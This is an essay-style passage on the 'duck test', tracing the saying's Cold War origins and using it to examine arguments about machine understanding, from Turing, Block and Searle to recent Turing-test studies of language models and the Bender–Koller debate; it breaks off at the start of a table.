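# The duck test and arguments over whether AI systems understand

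## What the duck test says and where it came from

The duck test is the inference that something probably belongs to a kind because it has the observable features of that kind. The name comes from the saying that if something looks like a duck, swims like a duck and quacks like a duck, it is probably a duck. People use it in politics, law and everyday argument, mostly to dismiss a subtle case that something is not what it appears to be.

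People on both sides of the argument over whether AI systems understand now use the saying. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield applies it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that because they behave as if they think and understand, people should assume that they probably do. Melanie Mitchell (2025), who quotes him in a review of his book *These Strange New Minds*, was not persuaded. Chris Zielinski, who read the review, objected in a letter that appears in Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck*. He wrote that a thing that quacks could be anything, and gave the example of a doll that says "Mama" when a child tilts it.

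A large language model is a neural network that its makers first train to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The task is older than neural networks. In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott starts with a program that only counts words, then adds the previous word as context, then the previous two. A model of English should give "salt and pepper" a higher probability than "salt and computer". A neural network makes these predictions using layers of simulated neurons with billions of weighted connections between them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the text that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model produces one likely piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and predicts again. Companies usually then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings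 of its answers, so that it responds helpfully to questions.

### Origin of the saying

Many retellings credit the line to James Whitcomb Riley (1849–1916), a popular Indiana poet, probably wrongly. The word researcher Barry Popik states in *If it looks like a duck, walks like a duck* that the phrase appears nowhere in Riley's work. John Baker (2024) could not find it either, according to *The Duck Test*, his post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, though he had not searched the works in full.

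Baker's post prompted other members to look for early uses, and they found mostly riddles. Garson O'Toole (2024) found a London newspaper story from 1907 in which a grandfather asks what has soft fur, a long tail and green eyes and quacks like a duck. The answer is a cat, and the quack was there to make the riddle harder. Bonnie Taylor-Blake (2024) found an American joke from 1918 about a thing that has feathers and quacks like a duck. The answer this time is a duck, but she noted that the joke is a riddle and not a test.

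The documented history of the test itself starts in 1946 with Emil Mazey, a Detroit labour leader and later secretary-treasurer of the United Automobile Workers. At a union meeting, Mazey had objected to a resolution as Communist, and the man who proposed it challenged Mazey to prove that he was dealing with a Communist. "I can't prove you are a Communist," Mazey answered. But when he saw a bird that quacked and walked like a duck, had a duck's feathers and webbed feet, and kept company with ducks, he was "certainly going to assume that he IS a duck". The *Milwaukee Sentinel* told the story that September and reported that "Quack! Quack!" had become a rallying cry for anti-Communists in Detroit union halls. The retort reached a Senate committee early in 1947. In a version a witness told a House committee that March, the union man *knows* that the bird is a duck, whereas Mazey had only assumed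 it.

James B. Carey, secretary-treasurer of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, went further in September 1948. He was asked whether he believed that any leaders of the electrical workers' union, who had earlier pushed him out as its president, were members of the Communist Party. Carey replied, "I don't think that makes any difference," and ended his version of the saying with a flat "he's a duck".

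Richard C. Patterson Jr., the United States ambassador to Guatemala, applied the test to that country in the draft of a speech to a Rotary Club, dated 24 March 1950. He imagined a farmyard bird that has no label but looks, swims and quacks like a duck, so that an observer concludes that it is one "whether he's wearing a label or not". Patterson did not coin the test, since Mazey's retort came four years earlier, but James Lusher (2010) credits him with it in *SUCCESS*, a history of the CIA's 1954 operation against Guatemala. Patterson also drafted the speech before Jacobo Arbenz, the president whom that operation overthrew, won office, though later retellings tend to say it was directed at Arbenz's government. The Phrase Finder's *If it looks like a duck* includes rival attributions to Walter Reuther, the president of Mazey's union, and to Senator Joseph McCarthy.

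The early users were identifying Communists without proof, as Mazey admitted. The American novelist Alvah Bessie, who went to prison in 1950 for refusing to answer a congressional committee's questions, complained about this. In the 1975 edition of *Men in Battle*, quoted by Popik, he wrote that judging people by such parallels makes it "really very easy to convict people who have committed no crime". A union member who shared the party's views on wages and foreign policy, and had friends in it, would count as a Communist under Mazey's test without ever having joined.

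### What kind of inference it is

In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all ducks quack and this bird is a duck, then it quacks. The duck test goes in the other direction, from the quack to the duck. As a deduction, this is a fallacy, because other things might quack too.

The duck test fits better under what philosophers call abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means provisionally accepting a hypothesis because it explains the observations better than its rivals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) opens with the example of Tim and Harry, who have ended their friendship after a terrible row. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the best explanation is that they have made up. The premises don't guarantee this conclusion. It also doesn't rest on statistics about people who quarrel or jog together, which distinguishes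 it from induction in the narrow sense. An example of such induction is inferring that Louise speaks both Dutch and French because she is a Flemish college student and 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both.

New information can undo an abduction even when all the old information was true. Suppose we learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. They did quarrel and they did jog together, but the jogging is no longer much reason to think they are friends. Similarly, finding a battery compartment in the bird would undermine the conclusion that it is a duck. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid no matter what premises are added.

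The duck test can also go wrong when the best explanation someone has thought of is only, in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". A birdwatcher who considers only ducks, geese and swans will settle on a duck, and will be wrong if the thing on the water is a decoy. Some philosophers reply that we should accept a hypothesis only if it is also a good enough explanation in its own right, but they still lack a criterion for "good enough".

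Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", meant something weaker by it. In his schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces, someone observes a surprising fact and notices that it would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true. This gives them only a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true, and testing comes afterwards. The novelist Douglas Adams's parody of the duck test is close to Peirce's view. In the parody, if something looks and quacks like a duck, "we have at least to consider the possibility" that it is a small aquatic bird.

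### Evidence, definition or rule of treatment

People who invoke the duck test can mean quite different things by it, and much depends on which.

On the evidential reading, something that behaves like a duck is probably a duck, though further evidence can overturn that conclusion. Mazey's retort, taken literally, fits this reading. He concedes that he has no proof that the man is a Communist, but assumes that he is one. Whether the man is a Communist is a matter of fact, so Mazey could be wrong.

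Carey's answer is harder to refute, because if party membership makes no difference, a list of members without the union leaders' names on it doesn't prove him wrong. This is the definitional reading, in which behaving like a thing is all it takes to be that thing. Carey may not have meant it so strictly. He also said that a door-opener for the party was worse than a member, which suggests he may just have thought conduct mattered more than membership.

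On the practical reading, whatever behaves like a duck should be treated as one for the purpose at hand. Baker describes the test this way, calling it "quintessentially unreliable" as a guide to ornithology but well regarded as a way of considering legal consequences. When California revoked the tax exemption of the health insurer Blue Shield, a consumer advocate said in 2015 that a body that looks and talks like a duck should be "taxed like a duck". The advocate did not need a theory of what a charity really is, because it is sensible to tax an organisation by what it does. But the same reading can also excuse acting on a charge whether or not it is true. John Peurifoy, a later ambassador to Guatemala, said after talking to Arbenz that he talked, thought and acted like a Communist, and that "if he is not one, he will do until one comes along".

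The difference between the evidential and definitional readings carries straight over to AI. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, observe that when researchers score a system on a test, it is often unclear whether they take the performance to be understanding or to be evidence of it. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time:

- LOOK-UP retrieves stored observations, and gets 83% of the test questions right.
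- EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws (half the gravitational acceleration times the time squared). It ignores air friction, so it gets only 76% right.

Someone who holds that performance constitutes understanding should say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. Someone who accepts the same results but treats performance as indirect evidence of understanding can look inside both programs and prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time.

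It is easy to slide between two readings of the duck test. Trott, who gave the name "duck test view" to the behavioural position on language models, first states it as the view that if models behave as if they understand language, then they understand. Trott later says that such a model *probably* understands. The first wording makes a machine that behaves perfectly but understands nothing impossible by definition, while the second makes it only unlikely.

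### How much a quack is worth

An advantage of the evidential reading is that it can be quantified. Suppose one in ten birds on a pond is a duck, and in the time an observer watches, a duck quacks with probability 0.9 and any other bird with probability 0.01. Among 1,000 birds, 90 of the 100 ducks quack, and so do 9 of the 900 other birds. Since 90 of the 99 quacking birds are ducks, a quack raises the chance that a bird is a duck from 10% to about 91%.

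A shortcut from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is to multiply the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. The odds on a duck before the quack are 1 to 9, so multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is the same 91%.

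Now keep the ducks exactly as they are and change only the other birds:

| Chance that a non-duck quacks | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a duck after a quack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 90 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, quacking is no evidence that something is a duck, even though ducks quack as often as in the other rows. The strength of the test depends on how often non-ducks quack, which we can't learn by studying ducks.

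Zielinski objects that a quacking thing *could* be something else, but this is true in every row of the table, including the first, where the test works well. To weaken the test, he also needs to show that things without understanding often produce fluent language, and the doll, which says only one word, is weak evidence of that. A better argument would start from the fact that developers train language models to imitate human text.

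The starting proportion matters too. If only one bird in a thousand is a duck, the same quack, with the same ratio of 90, raises the chance of a duck to only about 8%. Bayes' rule doesn't supply the starting proportion, so someone has to provide it. An observer can count the birds on a pond, but Mazey had no such count for his union meeting, and nobody has one for minds.

Adding more features helps less than the saying suggests. Suppose swimming like a duck has a likelihood ratio of 10. Combined with the quack, it would raise the odds from 10:1 to 100:1, but only if the two features occur independently both among ducks and among non-ducks. If the nine other birds that quacked are all decoys built to swim as well as ducks do, watching them swim adds no evidence.

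### Vaucanson's duck

A machine that quacked like a duck existed two centuries before the saying. In the late 1730s the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck of gilded copper and exhibited it in Paris. It flapped its wings, drank, quacked, took grain from the exhibitor's hand and, after a short pause, excreted something that looked like digested grain. Vaucanson wrote that the food dissolved in the stomach and passed through tubes, but he did not claim that it could nourish the duck.

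In fact the duck digested nothing. In 1783 an observer noticed that the grain went no further than the bottom of the mouth tube, and reasoned that the pause between eating and excreting was much too short for anything to dissolve. Somebody must have loaded the tail with fake droppings before each show. The conjurer Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin, who said he repaired the duck in the 1840s (it may have been a copy), described the droppings as breadcrumbs dyed green.

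Trott traces the saying to this machine, but none of the early uses Popik collected mentions it, and the connection is probably a later guess.

Spectators could see that the duck was metal, so they were unlikely to mistake it for a live bird. But they saw grain go in and droppings come out, and wrongly inferred that the duck had digested the grain. On the evidential reading, this was a fair inference that failed because the builder had deliberately produced the signs from which people infer digestion, and closer observation revealed the trick. The definitional reading, which hardly anyone would accept for digestion, implies that the duck really did digest the grain, because taking in grain and producing droppings is all that digestion means.

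## Can behaviour prove that a machine thinks?

When it comes to thought, the definitional reading has had serious defenders, and people often count the British mathematician Alan Turing among them.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human.

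Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and lets the interrogator bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a move in a chess endgame, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may have intended the error, because he wrote later in the paper that a machine would make deliberate mistakes to avoid giving itself away. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

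The most relevant objection came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who said in a 1949 lecture that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same view implies that the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. Each of us could believe that we alone think, but Turing wrote that instead of arguing about it, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks".

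Turing also pointed out that oral examiners already use a version of the game to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining the sonnet-writing machine this way. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

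### A pen pal for life

In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned Turing's reply into a more demanding argument. If we had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, he argued, we would not need to have seen them to infer that they had a mind. If a machine could do the same, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. The machine would have to be indistinguishable from a human pen pal to any judge, for life, rather than fool judges for five minutes. Harnad thought even this test was too narrow, because a computer could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with a letter. He therefore preferred a "Total Turing Test", which a robot would have to pass by acting in the world as well as by writing.

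*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends Harnad's conclusion as a default that further evidence can defeat, but grants that we have more evidence about a person we meet face to face than about a machine. Each of us knows that we have a mind ourselves, and can see that other people have similar bodies and act as we do. A human correspondent therefore starts with high odds of having a mind before writing a word, and a machine does not. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* objects that we credit people with thought first because they look human and only then because they respond coherently. This describes a habit without justifying it, and Harnad can answer that we never see the pen pal's face. The starting odds still differ, though a lifetime of letters might overcome the difference where five minutes of chat would not.

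### Which reading did Turing hold?

There is good reason to think Turing held the definitional reading. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the game, which seems to imply that thinking is nothing more than playing the game well. In *The Turing Test*, French (2000) calls the test "a simple operational definition of intelligence", meaning one that defines intelligence by the result of a procedure.

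Other passages in Turing's paper are hard to reconcile with the view that thinking simply means passing the imitation game. He declined to define "think" at the start. He also conceded that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but fail the game because it is so unlike what a person does, which that view rules out. His oral examination is meant to discover whether a student really understands, which assumes there is a fact to discover. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, conclude that Turing never made indistinguishability from a human logically sufficient for thought.

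The view that behaviour is evidence of thought fits Turing's arguments better, though not his remark that the question of whether machines can think is meaningless. Harnad fits this view more clearly. He wrote that the problem is not one of definition, and in his earlier *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* he accepted that no Turing test can guarantee a mind.

### Language models take the test

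In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was the human. They ran the study on undergraduates in San Diego and then on paid participants from the online platform Prolific, for 1,023 games in all. A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human, so 50% means that interrogators did no better than guessing.

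| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Given these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat the real humans significantly more often than chance in both groups. An earlier study by the same researchers, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), used an easier format in which the judge talks to only one witness. Judges in that study judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to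 be human 67% of the time.

ELIZA was in the study to check that interrogators were paying attention. It is a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for keywords and returns stock phrases. A sentence with "father" in it might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Nobody thinks ELIZA understands anything, yet it beat a real person in nearly a quarter of its games. Some interrogators picked it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

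Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate from 36% to 73%, but a paragraph about slang and short replies can hardly have doubled what the model understood. Interrogators also rarely tested understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human.

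"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues against the conclusion that the models won by tricks alone, because a model wins only by seeming more human than a real person in the same game. That is a fair point about a win rate of 73%, which ELIZA came nowhere near, since a model has to follow a conversation to do so well. But following about eight short messages is much less than Turing's oral examination required, and far less than a lifetime of correspondence would require.

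### Three claims that cannot all be true

The result sharpens a puzzle that the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport had set out a few months earlier. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, lists three claims:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass the Turing test.
3. Current language models are "stochastic parrots" (systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning) and do not think.

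These three claims cannot all be true. Before 2025 a sceptic could deny claim 2 outright. Now a sceptic can do so only by asking for a harder test than the standard one, with longer conversations or expert judges. Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who chat as they would with anyone, from "incredulous" experts, who probe for what the machine lacks. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most successful interrogators said something strange or tried to trick the model into dropping its instructions.

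Someone who accepts that the models passed has to give up claim 1 or claim 3. On the definitional reading, claim 1 is true by definition, so the models think. On the evidential reading, claim 1 should say only that whatever passes *probably* thinks, which is consistent with claims 2 and 3. But if claims 2 and 3 are both true, at least one kind of thing passes without thinking, so later passes should count as weaker evidence of thinking.

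Rapaport's own view is closer to the practical reading. He holds that whether we consider a system intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is, since people will act on what the system tells them whether or not it really is intelligent.

### Block's lookup-table machine

Harder tests won't help the definitional reading if something could pass any test and still not think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described such a machine. Its programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour, and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense throughout. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences,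 types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on.

The argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup-table machine could have that capacity.
3. The lookup-table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Block defends it on the grounds that a programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand, and he says the machine itself "has the intelligence of a toaster". It is the LOOK-UP program from the falling-objects example with all the gaps filled in.

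Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that merely echo someone else's intelligence. In his example, a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. Once we learn this, we stop crediting Jones with the brilliance, without changing the meaning of any word. The example answers the objection that Block is just inventing a new meaning for "intelligent", because we normally judge intelligence by what people do.

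### Is the machine too big to matter?

The usual objection to the lookup table is that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible 100-word exchanges. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could cover exchanges of only 20 words. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ exchanges are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10³⁰⁰ entries.

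In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) used the physics of storing and moving information to work out more carefully how long a test a machine could pass with memorised replies. His blog post *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at no more than a few seconds.

Block considered ways to shrink the lookup table. Instead of every sensible conversation, the machine could store one good reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 words, that leaves 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. The machine could use Basic English, but even its 850 words allow about 10²⁹³ exchanges of 100 words. His more promising idea combines a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's. People misread things, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as a person could make many similar lapses and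 still pass.

So the calculation shows that no real machine could store the complete table. A machine that passes a test of reasonable length has to produce replies that nobody stored in advance. This does not prove that the machine understands, because the calculation does not rule out compressed tables and shortcuts that work for the conversations people actually have.

Some philosophers argue that to explain how a compact program could pass a behavioural test, we would have to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He finds it very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it would mean that of two programs with exactly the same behaviour, only the one that is small enough has a mind.

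None of this makes the definitional reading correct, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, including ones that physics forbids. Block needed his machine only to be logically possible. If a defender adds that intelligence is responding sensibly *without* an enormous table, the definition then depends on what happens inside the machine, as Block argued it should.

Block's lookup table barely weakens the view that behaviour is evidence of thinking. In a 1997 mailing-list post on the lookup table, Mitchell Porter compared the Turing test to a thermometer. Rising mercury is a good reason to believe that a liquid is hot, even though being hot isn't the same thing as making mercury rise, and other things can make it rise too. Block's machine is like a bird that quacks perfectly but isn't a duck, and no such machine exists.

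### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle aimed at a broader target. Block's argument concerns one absurdly simple program, whereas Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that no program at all is enough for understanding. Suppose that someone locks Searle, who knows no Chinese, in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. His argument has three steps:

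1. In following the rules, Searle does everything that a computer does in running the program.
2. Searle does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

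This answer is weaker than it looks. Step 2 concerns what Searle can tell about himself, and a defender can say that the memorised program is a second system, whose understanding he has no access to. Searle finds this absurd, but he needs a reason why a system can't understand something that the person running it does not. If we picture a short rulebook, it is also easy to agree that nothing in the room understands, but intuition is a poor guide to a program that really could converse like a native speaker.

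The *other-minds reply* repeats Turing's answer to Jefferson. We know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if we credit them with understanding, we must also credit a computer that behaves as they do. Searle answered that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that it can't be just running a program with the right output, because the man in the room does that without understanding.

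Searle and Turing are partly addressing different questions. If Searle is right about the Chinese room, he has refuted the definitional reading of the Turing test, on which passing the test is what it means to think. But Harnad can accept that and still hold that a lifetime of good letters is excellent evidence of a mind. A single imagined room, like Zielinski's doll, doesn't show that systems without understanding are likely to write such letters.

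The success of language models doesn't refute Searle either, because the Chinese room argument already assumes that a program can produce perfect answers. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) argues that neural networks now do things Searle thought were specific to biological brains, such as recognising faces without laborious geometry, and that this is empirical evidence against his argument. It is evidence against some of what Searle believed about brains, but not against the Chinese room argument.

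### A system that passes every test

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) ask whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Z does better than people on every language test, including any that someone might invent later. It runs on ordinary computer hardware, and anyone can inspect its code and training data. It seems to have no experiences, which makes it the chatbot version of a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that is physically identical to a human but feels nothing.

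People who think behaviour can prove that a machine thinks rely on what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which means that a system understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. According to Goldstein and Stanovsky, people who disagree think that understanding also requires consciousness.

Block's answer is that whether a machine, Z, thinks depends on how it works inside. One reply is that Z can't be a lookup table, because language allows endlessly many texts and Z's memory is finite, so some text would defeat it. But Block had already pointed out that people are finite too, and that no human could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years. A big enough table could cover every conversation that anyone will live to have.

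Z is still useful for finding out what a disagreement is about. A critic might say that today's models don't understand because they make mistakes no person would make, but that Z would understand. That disagreement is about evidence, and better models could change the critic's mind. If a critic says that even Z wouldn't understand, no test result can matter, because the disagreement is about what understanding is. Others will want to read Z's code before they answer, because they treat behaviour as evidence of what goes on inside, and the code would let them check that directly.

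## The dispute over whether language models understand

People disagree about whether today's language models understand, even though anyone can test them. In 2022 Trott divided the debate into two camps. One holds the duck test view, that a model's behaviour is enough to determine whether it understands. The other holds what Trott calls *axiomatic rejection*, the view that language models can't understand, however well they perform, because they lack something that understanding requires.

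Anyone who holds that no language model can understand must reject as flawed any test of understanding that a model passes, including tests that psychologists use on people. One such test is the false-belief task, which checks whether someone realises that another person believes something untrue. By 2022 GPT-3 was getting close to human scores on it. Duck testers have to say how many tests a model must pass. Trott asks whether one test would be enough, or five, and whether the pass mark should be the average human score. He suspects that many answers will seem arbitrary.

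I think both camps can soften these consequences. A rejecter can say that a test works for people but not for machines, just as an eye chart works except on patients who have memorised the letters. A duck tester who treats behaviour as evidence doesn't need a pass mark, because each result raises or lowers the odds that the system understands. Trott calls himself "more of a duck tester at heart", but warns that models can pass some tests by using shortcuts. BERT, an early Google model, did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another by picking up on telltale words. When researchers removed these cues, its score fell to chance.

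### Learning from form alone

The best-known argument for axiomatic rejection comes from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the observable marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which is what people use form to convey. On their account, understanding an expression means working out the speaker's communicative intent. Their argument has three premises:

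1. Meaning links form to something outside language.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. Form alone cannot supply the link.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text its developers give it.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus, which has never seen anything on land, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

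The octopus is assumed to be as intelligent as we like, so its failure must come from what it had to learn from. Searle in the Chinese room never gives a wrong answer, but the octopus eventually does. The story therefore implies a testable prediction that a system trained on form will fail when it meets something new. Current chatbots can say a lot about bears and sticks, but this isn't a fair test, because the internet gave them plenty of advice about bears that the octopus couldn't get from the cable. A fairer test would be a problem whose answer nobody has ever written down.

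### The mind that readers imagine

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language model's writing can seem meaningful even if the model doesn't understand it, because readers supply the meaning themselves. To make sense of a text, we imagine what its writer believes, what we have in common with them and what they were trying to tell us. We do this automatically, even for writers we have never met, and we can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 produced a fluent biography of a Russian mercenary leader, listing the battalions he commanded and when. Bender, Gebru and colleagues call such text only "seemingly coherent" because, in their view, readers supply the coherence too.

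This explains how people could perceive understanding where there is none, as they did with much simpler programs. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program ELIZA, expected anyone who saw its rules to realise that it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

But readers would imagine a mind behind the text whether or not there was one, since they do the same with letters from friends. So the 2021 paper gives good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands, but not to think it false. To argue that it is false, Bender and colleagues rely on the premise that a system can't learn meaning from form. Readers imagining a mind also doesn't explain success on tests that no reader has to judge, such as whether a program written by a chatbot runs and gives the right output.

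Bender's position has barely changed as the models have improved. In her 2026 article she accepts that chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, but holds that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". Her list of press appearances, *Media*, includes a Swiss radio interview from July 2025 headlined with the claim that AI is a stochastic parrot that cannot reason. *El País* headlined its February 2026 interview with Bender and Alex Hanna with the claim that we think there is a mind behind AI text but there are only numbers. She revisited the parrots paper in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 30 June 2026.

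Her co-author Margaret Mitchell defended the phrase in March 2026 in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. According to Mitchell, the opposing argument is that language models produce fluent language, people associate fluent language with intelligence, and therefore the models are intelligent. She calls this an error in logic. It is an error if the argument is meant as a deduction, but under the evidential version of the duck test, fluency only makes intelligence more likely.

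### Do the three premises hold?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the first premise. They argue that a word's meaning comes mostly from its *conceptual role*, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. For example, a postage stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A stamp could be made of glass, or be a scent used by intelligent ants, so the word's meaning can't depend on a list of objects we have seen. "Perpetual motion machine" is also meaningful, although no such machine can exist. On this view, a model that correctly relates stamps to letters, payment and delivery has learned part of what "stamp" means, and the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means even if it couldn't find one.

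This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks meaning is just reference to objects. It is weaker against Bender and Koller, who define meaning in terms of what speakers intend, because people can also intend to convey something about perpetual motion. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) gave an example of how much depends on intent. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, but then denies having recommended the umbrella. We can't tell from the word "yes" whether they had. Piantadosi and Hill think large models probably plan implicitly what their sentences will achieve, but they offer much less support for this than for their claim about conceptual roles.

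The third premise looks doubtful to me. People with concepts wrote the text, so it may be possible to work back from the text to the concepts, much as physicists worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from measurements along one dimension. This shows that we can't tell just by thinking about it whether text contains enough information about meaning, though it doesn't prove that it does.

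*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes two ways a model's internal states might connect to the world. Their structure might match the structure of things in the world, or they might be connected through causal history, since people wrote the word "coconut" partly because they had dealings with coconuts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that a model only borrows this connection from people. That is fair, but people borrow many such connections too. Most people who talk about quarks are connected to them only through what physicists have written. Still, people have also handled sticks and coconuts, whereas a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with anything it describes.

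The second premise was true of models in 2020 but isn't true of many today. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that people coined "stochastic parrot" for systems that did little except predict the next piece of text, and that today's systems are very different. Developers also train models on images, which aren't linguistic form, and on feedback about their answers. Models that write software can run it and detect what goes wrong. Bender and Koller themselves acknowledged that a model trained on other kinds of data or through social interaction might partly understand.

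So their argument doesn't apply, as it stands, to a model that has learned from pictures. Bender can turn to a different requirement. The parrots paper distinguishes steering a model's output from giving it communicative intent, and suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. But accountability seems to me a poor test of understanding, since a child may understand a sentence without being accountable for much.

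### The case for general intelligence

The most ambitious recent use of the duck test is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that AI does. They point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and they see no reason to treat machines differently. In their view, no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. This is an inference to the best explanation, since intelligence is supposed to explain a wide range of successes better than any rival explanation does.

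Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their three tiers of evidence:

| Tier | What it requires |
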